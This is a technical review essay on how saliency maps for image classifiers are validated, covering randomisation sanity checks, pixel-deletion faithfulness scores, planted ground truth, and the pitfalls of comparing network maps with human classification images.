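*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests to detect saliency methods that behave like edge detectors. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency map at each step. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that describes what the network learned should change. The second test trained a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. This network could reach over 95% accuracy on those pictures by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

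Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map after all the weights had been randomized. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The signs of its values became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird stayed visible much longer.

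If a saliency map still outlines the bird after the network is randomised, it would presumably still match people's clicks, even though the network could no longer recognise birds. Human benchmarks could control for this by computing each method's agreement score again on a randomised network. Only the difference between the two scores could reflect anything the network had learned.

Later work showed that randomisation can also mislead. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a method that produced pure noise would pass easily, because its maps never resemble one another. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they passed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do poorly when researchers randomise the network. But they did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients when Binder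 and colleagues covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output.

An accurate map should also keep some similarity to the original when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG16 and found that LRP maps still left areas such as water, grass and skin dark. In ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass some layers, the category scores remained correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomised.

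*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes sensitivity to the network's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. That seems right as long as nobody ranks methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues explain why a map might change only a little while the lower layers are intact. Their defence is less convincing for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

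### Hiding pixels

Deletion tests are closer to what faithfulness means, because they change the picture and measure the effect on the output. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ makes no errors. Removing the suppressor, $x_2$, leaves an output of $y + d$ and raises the average squared error to 1. Removing $x_1$ leaves $-d$ and raises the error to 2. A map therefore gets credit for marking the background patch. This is the right result for a test of what the output depends on, although Haufe and colleagues consider it a flaw because the patch has no association with the category.

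The more serious problem is that the result depends on how the experimenter hides the pixels. In the wafer study, blurring them reversed the ranking of the networks. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score describes the combination of model, saliency method and way of hiding pixels, not the saliency method alone.

One widely used score, Faithfulness Correlation, may not measure anything in its usual form. To compute it, the experimenter hides a random set of pixels, records how much the output changes, and adds up the importance the map gave those pixels. After repeating this several times with new sets, the experimenter correlates the changes with the sums. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, computed the score for 13 saliency methods on eight networks, seven of them vision transformers of various designs. The average scores all lay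 between −0.072 and 0.085. A test of whether the methods ranked consistently across networks gave $p = 0.57$, so the score could not separate good methods from bad ones.

Nishankar and colleagues hid 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per picture. The correlation between two unrelated sets of 20 numbers typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and the scores for individual pictures varied by 0.22 to 0.25. So the score for a single picture behaved much as it would if the map were unrelated to the network. In a follow-up paper, *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the networks, because modern transformers can lose an important region and hardly change their answer. But the scores were also close to zero for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. A simpler explanation is that 224 pixels are less than half a percent of a picture with 50,176,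 so hiding them has little effect on any network. Larger sets or more repetitions might work better, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used.

### Results that don't carry over between networks

The same benchmark also scored maps by whether their brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. This score also measures agreement with people, because it relies on human labels of where the object is, and it has the same weakness when a network relies on the background. Grad-CAM hit the box in 98% of pictures on ResNet-50, but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, one of the newest designs, which is slightly less often than a random point would. The ranking of methods also varied between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks. A method known to work well on convolutional networks may therefore do badly on a transformer.

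The box is also too easy a target. Objects in these photographs tend to be large and central, and both Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 100% on some transformers. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of a map's total importance fell within the object's exact outline, no method they tested this way scored above 60% on any network, and Grad-CAM lost most of its lead. The *HiLRP* paper includes a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image as a control, much like Fel and colleagues' average click map. The spot depends on neither the picture nor the network, but it beat every real method on two measures of how well a map covers the object.

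A map can get a high location score even when its values are wrong by the standard of the method that produced it. The shares in an LRP map should add up to the network's score. When Nishankar and colleagues applied a version of LRP designed for simpler transformers to EfficientViT-B2, the shares added up to zero, yet the brightest pixel was on the object in 93% of pictures. The location score therefore could not detect the fault, although the map may not have been misleading, since shares with the wrong total could still rank the regions correctly. With the new method in *HiLRP*, the shares still add up to only 13 to 77% of the network's score, depending on the network. The two papers have the same lead author and many identical scores, so they don't independently confirm each other.

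### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing pictures so that they know which parts determine the category, as Domeniconi and colleagues did with shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Haufe and colleagues list other examples, including brain scans with artificial lesions and pictures in which the colour of one part of an object determines the category. Such tests are good at exposing faulty methods, but a method that passes may still fail on real photographs, because no artificial collection covers everything found in them.

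The answer key must also match what the trained model learned. Designers of a test know which features they planted, but the network may have learned to use others. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* therefore recommends checking the network's accuracy before assuming that it learned the intended rule. High accuracy is enough to support that assumption only if the network could not have achieved it using anything else in the image.

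Suppressor variables make it harder to decide which features a saliency map should highlight. A suppressor has no statistical dependency with the target, but a model can use it to improve its predictions. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important if it has a statistical dependency with the target, and reports that many popular methods do poorly by this standard. Some of the highlighted features it counts as errors would be correct in a test of faithfulness to the model, because the model does use the suppressor.

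The cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues raises the same question. All five of their saliency methods highlighted the watermark, even in networks that had never seen one in training. Those networks scored 0.90 on ordinary pictures and only 0.85 when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, so their output must have responded to the watermark to some extent, and an accurate map should show it. But the methods highlighted it about as strongly in these networks as in those that had learned to use it as a clue, which is hard to defend. The watermark also received much less importance when Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

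The safest way to check a saliency map is to change a feature in the image and measure how the network under test responds. Borji and Lin did this with the small cross that made the network classify zeros as ones, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did it by moving the horse watermark to a picture of a car. Both tests covered only a feature that the researchers already suspected or had planted themselves.

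### Low agreement as a warning

Human maps are more useful once a saliency method has passed tests of this kind on the network being studied. If an accurate saliency map doesn't match the human map, the second premise is probably false for that picture, and the network may be using a shortcut. The agreement score then measures something about the network instead of the method.

A low agreement score is stronger evidence of a shortcut when classifiers without one rarely get low scores. Suppose one in ten classifiers relies on a shortcut, and a validated method gives low agreement for 90% of those and 20% of the others. A low score then raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 33%, and a high score lowers it to about 1%. If the method works like an edge detector, low scores are equally common in both groups, and the probability stays at 10% whatever the score.

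In this example, two out of three warnings are false alarms. In practice, false alarms could come from a suppressor, an unreliable human map or a legitimate clue that people overlooked, such as the surface of the tennis court. Warnings can be checked by editing the picture, as with the horse. The saliency method also needs to be validated on the same type of network. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues compared saliency maps with estimates of how much each region contributes when the regions are revealed in random order. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these estimates was 0.52 on one transformer but only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. A mismatch between Grad-CAM's map and a human map would therefore provide very little evidence about EfficientViT-B2.

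Plausibility is useful in itself when people have to act on a map. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that explanations that match human expectations are easier to accept and interpret. For example, an inspector in a chip factory has to recognise what a heatmap shows before deciding whether the classifier found a real defect. If two methods are equally faithful, it makes sense to give the inspector the one that is easier to read.

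*There is More to Attention* goes further and suggests that explanations may give users valuable insights even when they are not strictly faithful. Whether they do depends on what the user wants to know. A heatmap that outlines a tumour can help a radiologist find it, even if the network relied on something else. But the same heatmap is dangerous if the radiologist is deciding whether to trust the network, because it suggests that the network relied on the tumour. Acceptance is also a poor measure of benefit. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

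## What similar or different maps say about how people and models see

Whether a network's saliency map and a person's classification image for the same task look alike or different, the maps alone don't show whether the network and the person process the picture in the same way. This is true even when both maps appear accurate, with the saliency method having passed the masking and editing tests on that network and the person having completed enough trials for a reliable classification image.

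### When the task forces the maps to agree

Some tasks leave an observer little choice about which pixels to use. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes one such task, in which people detect a bar at a known place in visual noise. The ideal template is zero everywhere except at the bar. A person and a network that both do the task well will have maps that peak there, even if they have nothing else in common.

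Efficiency shows how strong this pressure is. It is the squared ratio of the observer's $d'$ to the ideal $d'$, where $d'$ is the distance between the average decision variables for the two kinds of picture, measured in standard deviations. If the weights in each template average zero, a linear observer's efficiency in white noise can't exceed the squared correlation between its template and the ideal one. So if a person and a network both reach 80% efficiency, each template must correlate with the ideal at 0.89 or more. Two templates that close to the ideal must correlate with each other at 0.6 or more.

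At lower efficiency there is no such guarantee, but the ideal template still provides a baseline. Let $r_{HI}$ and $r_{NI}$ be the correlations of the human and network maps with the ideal template. If the two observers depart from the ideal in unrelated ways, the expected agreement score is:

$$r_{HN} = r_{HI}\,r_{NI}$$

If two observers' maps each correlate 0.8 with the ideal template and share nothing else, they should correlate 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) with each other. A score of 0.64 would show only that both observers had found the useful pixels. A score of 0.8 would mean that they share something more, and the partial correlation, controlling for the ideal template instead of the average click map, would be 0.44.

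Two similar maps are therefore most informative where both depart from the ideal template. In the illusory squares, for example, the empty gap influenced people even though that template is blank there. If a network's classification image also filled the gap, the task could not explain the match.

The baseline must match the noise in the experiment. According to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, the ideal weights for detecting a known signal $s$ are $\Sigma^{-1}s$, where $\Sigma$ is the noise's covariance matrix. Suppose the signal brightens only the first of three pixels, and the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends. The ideal weights are then proportional to $(2, -1, 0)$. The second pixel contains no signal, but it acts as a suppressor variable, which an observer can use to subtract part of the noise from the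 first. An experimenter who used the white-noise template $(1, 0, 0)$ as the baseline would mistake this optimal negative weight for a quirk shared by the person and the network.

The ideal template is harder to calculate for faces. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* explains that high-contrast features that vary a lot between individuals carry the most information about identity, so they deserve the most weight. Because the experiment used several target faces and morphs between them, the researchers had to build an image-based classifier to find the best weights. Nobody can calculate an ideal template for ordinary photographs, so the practical substitute is a simple reference observer.

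*Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour, 2017) compared how people, AlexNet and a pixel-level ideal observer told two cars apart in the same Bubbles images. The cars' position, size and rotation varied across 13 conditions. People tended to rely on the same parts of a car when it moved or turned, at least when the two cars were not very similar. The parts that AlexNet and the ideal observer relied on changed from condition to condition. Testing only one condition could not have revealed this difference.

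Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues also report that people largely disagreed with one another about which parts of a picture were useful. This finding is weaker because each person saw each picture through only 300 masks, and about 5% of the pixels would pass the significance test by chance. Some of the disagreement may therefore be sampling error.

### Same places, different rules

A map shows where an observer finds evidence, but not how the observer combines it. Suppose two patches of a picture, the ears and the snout, help observers recognise a dog, and each is visible on a random half of the trials. One observer answers "dog" after seeing either patch, and another only after seeing both.

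| Ears | Snout | "Either" observer | "Both" observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | Dog | Dog |
| Visible | Hidden | Dog | No dog |
| Hidden | Visible | Dog | No dog |
| Hidden | Hidden | No dog | No dog |

The ears are visible in two thirds of the trials where the "either" observer answers "dog" and in none of the trials where it answers "no dog". For the "both" observer, the proportions are all and one third. The difference is two thirds for each observer, and the same is true of the snout. The two observers therefore have identical maps, even though they disagree on half of the trials.

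In this version the "either" observer answers "dog" three times as often as the "both" observer, which would reveal that they differ. Adding noise that varies the brightness of each patch with a standard deviation of 1 can remove that clue. The "either" observer then answers "dog" if the brighter patch is above 0.54, and the "both" observer if the dimmer patch is above −0.54. Each observer now answers "dog" half the time, and both classification images have a value of 0.97 at each patch, but the observers still disagree on 34% of trials.

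The second-order kernels that Murray lists can distinguish the two rules. In the version with hidden patches, the experimenter codes each patch as 1 when visible and −1 when hidden. The experimenter then multiplies the two codes and subtracts the average product on "no dog" trials from the average on "dog" trials. The result is −4/3 for the "either" rule and 4/3 for the "both" rule.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found that a network and people performed similarly on a task but used different rules. They trained ResNet-50 to distinguish pictures with a closed outline from pictures with an open one. The network was right 99.95% of the time, and people 88%. People are thought to join the line segments into a whole, and a heatmap highlighting the outline would make it easy to believe that the network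 did the same.

But BagNet-33, a network that can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached nearly 90%. It seems to have relied on a loose end on a short line, a cue that worked because the distracting lines were all longer. ResNet-50 probably did not depend on this cue, since it still did well on pictures with shorter distracting lines, where BagNet-33 failed. But ResNet-50 showed no sign of using a general idea of closedness either. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when Funke and colleagues changed the colour or width of the lines, whereas people did just as well with white lines as with black ones.

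### Comparing decisions one at a time

Since the "either" and "both" observers differ in their individual answers, an experimenter can tell them apart by giving both the same pictures and comparing their answers trial by trial. A common score for this, error consistency, measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would predict. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that accuracy still affects it. If the accuracies differ by $d$, the score cannot exceed:

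$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

If one observer is right 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the score can be at most 0.2. A shared bias towards one answer can also raise the score.

Decision variable correlation avoids both problems by comparing the quantities that observers base their answers on. In the noise version of the dog example, the "either" observer's decision variable is the brightness of the brighter patch, and the "both" observer's is the brightness of the dimmer patch. These variables correlate at 0.47, although the two observers' classification images match perfectly.

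An earlier version of the method estimated the correlation from people's choices. Qian and colleagues instead calculated decision variables from activity inside networks and monkeys' brains. They used recordings from two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, with 100 neurons each in two visual areas, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, the researchers reduced the activity to 25 dimensions and found the axis that best separated the two. An image's position on that axis is its decision variable. They then correlated two observers' decision variables across the images within one category, and averaged the results over all categories and pairs. If the correlation included images from both categories, any two observers who can tell boats from cars would score well.

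They corrected for noise by splitting each observer's neurons or network units in half. They then divided the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of different observers by the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of the same observer.

The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged only 0.29 with the monkeys, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.70). Networks trained on larger collections averaged 0.24.

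Adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27, so adversarial training did not make them more like the monkeys. This fits the suspicion that such networks can agree well with people's clicks mainly because their gradient maps are easier to read, though a result from monkeys may not apply to people.

In this study, the monkeys viewed the images passively and the researchers chose the best axis for them, so the decision variables describe information available in the recorded neurons, not choices the animals made. The comparison between brains also used only two monkeys.

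Trial-by-trial comparisons with people also need a noise ceiling. If a person's internal noise contributes as much to each decision as the noise in the picture, a network with exactly the same template and no internal noise would give the same yes-or-no answer as the person on only 75% of noise-only trials. The person would give the same answer to a repeated noise field only 67% of the time.

### When the eye or the experiment makes the difference

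Human and model maps can differ for reasons other than a difference in processing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains this with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys, for example, but they stare longer at objects that appear to float without support. They seem to expect objects to fall, even though their clumsiness hides this expectation.

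Human vision is sharp at the centre of gaze and blurred towards the edges, while a network receives every part of a picture at the same resolution. If a person has to judge a large picture in a fraction of a second, fine detail near the border will be missing from the human map, even if the person would use that detail given time to look. The resulting map looks much like one with centre bias, but the cause is the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze.

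Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving humans machine limits, or choosing a suitable task for each. As an example of the first, he describes a study by Elsayed and colleagues of adversarial images, which are altered in ways that fool a network but are often invisible to people. The researchers placed a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, the alteration had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly became more likely to call it a dog. But people's accuracy fell by less than ten percent, so the retina accounts for only part of the difference between people and networks.

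Human answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the picture, including attention, motivation, learning, adaptation and the person's previous answers (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014, *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*). Occasional random key presses act like internal noise, and a tendency to repeat the last answer acts like a shifting criterion, so neither changes the pattern of a linear observer's classification image. But learning and adaptation can change the template during the experiment, in which case the map mixes the old and new templates.

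Adding the same noise to pictures may not put people and networks under equal conditions. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had people and three networks sort pictures into 16 categories. A little added noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 90% to 44% and AlexNet's from 70% to 19%, but people's only from 80.5% to 75%. In strong noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every picture as a bottle. An observer that gives the same answer on every trial has no classification image, although an experimenter could still compute one from the network's scores.

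These are old networks, and some of the models that Tousi and colleagues tested in 2025 recognised partly covered pictures better than people did. But a matched experiment still has a problem whenever the two observers tolerate noise differently. If the experimenter gives them the same noise, the task is much harder for one of them, and adjusting the noise until they are equally accurate means that they see different pictures. For linear observers, the choice doesn't affect the pattern of the map. For other observers, the safest approach is to do both and check that the conclusion holds.

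### Choosing the pictures fairly

Funke and colleagues turn concerns like these into a checklist of five points. Researchers should:

- isolate the property they want to compare;
- make the experimental conditions as similar as possible;
- separate mechanisms that are enough for a task from those that are necessary for it;
- test whether a result holds in other settings;
- watch for human bias in how they design and interpret the experiment.

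Their example for matching conditions concerns small crops of photographs. Ullman and colleagues had cropped and blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average, compared with a drop of 0.14 for computer programs given the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lacked.

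But people's answers had determined where the cropping stopped. When Funke and colleagues let BagNet-33's own answers guide the search, its probability for the correct category dropped by 0.99 at the last step. The figures aren't fully comparable, since 0.71 is a share of people and 0.99 is a change in one network's probability. Still, the result removes the reason to think that only people depend sharply on small details. The crops differed, so people and the network relied on different details. Similarly, a difference between a person's map and a model's is evidence that they rely on different details, but not that only people depend sharply on small ones.

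### Deciding before all the evidence is in

Most of the theory behind classification images assumes that a person adds up the whole stimulus and then compares the total with a criterion. In many tasks people seem to collect evidence over time and stop when they have enough. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, worked out how this affects the result. In the simplest model, the person answers as soon as the accumulated evidence reaches a bound $B$ on either side. The expected difference between the average stimuli for the two answers, at time $t$, is then:

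$$K(t) = \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{B}\,w(t)$$

Here $w(t)$ is the weight the person gives to the stimulus at time $t$, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the stimulus's random changes. Stopping early causes no problem in this case, because the experimenter knows when the person stopped and leaves out everything after that.

In many experiments the stimulus stays on for a fixed time, and the experimenter doesn't know when the person decided. Anything shown after that moment has no influence on the decision, so the estimated weights decline over time even if the true ones are constant. Measuring reaction times helps, but the delay between deciding and pressing the key varies from trial to trial, which also distorts the estimates.

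Okazawa and colleagues were mainly concerned with changes over time, but stopping early could also distort a spatial map if a person checks regions one at a time. Suppose someone looks at the eyes of a noisy face first and the mouth second, and gives them equal weight. If the noise at the eyes is more than half a standard deviation from zero, which happens on 62% of trials, the person answers without checking the mouth. The expected classification image is 1.46 at the eyes and 0.59 at the mouth, whereas a network that always adds the noise from both regions would have 1.13 at each. The human map correctly shows how much each region influenced the answers, but it would be wrong to infer that the person considers the mouth weaker evidence.

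*Response-locked classification image analysis of perceptual decision making in contrast detection* applies reverse correlation to stimuli that change over time and aligns the noise to the moment of response instead of the start of the trial. This can show what triggered a decision. But because a person responds when a fluctuation carries the evidence over a bound, the noise just before the decision looks especially influential even if the person's weighting of the evidence never changes. Okazawa and colleagues recommend fitting an explicit model of the decision and comparing its predictions with the measured result.

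### Agreement on nonsense images

Better controls can also weaken a reported similarity. Zhou and Firestone studied images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a network confidently labels as, say, a crossword puzzle. Because a network trained on ImageNet has to pick one of 1,000 labels, Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a list too. In one version with 48 labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

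Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people had chosen the network's label for only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. The 90% figure was the share of participants who agreed with the network, and a participant counted as agreeing if they matched its label on at least two of 48 images. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. In the two experiments of this type, none of the 335 participants matched the network on at least half of the images.

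Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the agreement depended on the other labels in the list. One image, which the network called a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an obvious guess when the alternatives are random objects, but not when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when choosing from four random labels per image and 28.5% of the time when choosing from four plausible ones. Guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its labels from all 1,000 options with over 99% confidence.

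In another experiment they used images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were plausible, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. Firestone's second recommendation, limiting people to the network's labels, is reasonable, but he applied it with a short list of unrelated labels, which makes the task much easier for people than it was for the network. The same could happen in a reverse-correlation experiment. If the only alternative to "dog" is "teapot", a person and a network may both need only a patch of fur to choose "dog".

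### Broken outlines

An easy task can hide large differences between how well people and networks recognise objects. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on pictures of everyday objects. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 12 categories. They and most networks did very well on the full-colour pictures. The researchers then replaced the objects' outlines with scattered fragments, either short line segments that followed the outline or dots without direction. With 35% of the fragments, people were still right half the time, while most networks were barely above the chance level of 8%.

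Part of this gap came from how the networks had to answer. When the researchers trained a new final step for each network on 120 fragmented pictures, accuracy improved considerably. But as the researchers added fragments, people's accuracy still rose about three times as fast as the networks'. Networks trained on more images did better, and the largest, trained on about five billion, came closer to people. GPT-4o, which was not among the 1,038, was nearly as good as people without any extra training.

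Both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues infer that networks learn to join up contours from large amounts of data, and that this ability underlies human-like object recognition. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the same comparison in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*. They stress that networks can recognise objects without joining up contours, and suggest that the two abilities may be separate even in people. They also describe all the networks as far below human level on the fragments, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of the largest ones.

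The cautious reading seems better supported. The link between the preference for segments and overall accuracy is a correlation across networks, and training small networks on fragments made them slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures. A map made from an intact picture may not show whether an observer joins the segments of an outline into a shape or adds up local cues, because either observer's map could follow the edge of a banana. Breaking up the edge would affect the two kinds of observer differently.

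### What a fair comparison needs

These cases suggest the following controls, each of which guards against a particular mistake:

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compute the ideal template, or the map of a simple reference observer, for the same noise | Taking agreement that the task forces for a shared strategy |
| Give both observers the same noise fields and compare their decisions trial by trial | Treating "either" and "both" as one rule |
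| Test both on new pictures for which the possible rules predict different answers | Assuming that a network on a closed outline has grasped closedness |
| Repeat some trials to measure the person's consistency | Mistaking internal noise for a difference in features |
| Match picture size, sharpness and exposure time | Mistaking the limits of the eye for a difference in processing |
| Compare at equal noise and again at equal accuracy | Comparing a person who is coping with a network that is guessing |
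| Include a condition that leaves the whole picture visible | Mistaking a strategy that masking created for the usual one |
| Offer both observers the same answers, including close competitors | Inflating agreement with easy alternatives |
| Select critical pictures separately for each observer | Concluding that only people depend on small details |
| Record reaction times and vary the exposure | Mistaking early stopping for a low weight |
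| Report average agreement and its spread across people | Presenting two matches in 48 as agreement |

An experiment can match viewing conditions for people's and models' answers without matching them for their maps. In *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022) followed the advice of Firestone and of Funke and colleagues by showing people pictures for 150 milliseconds, following each with a noise mask, and having them choose from twelve everyday categories. They also retrained AlexNet on pictures that stayed sharp only where people had looked, but this did not make its Grad-CAM maps significantly more human-like. The human maps came from gaze recorded in a separate block, where each picture stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds because people need time to move their eyes. The human answers and maps therefore reflected different ways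 of looking. Reverse correlation works with 150-millisecond exposures, so a single experiment could provide both.
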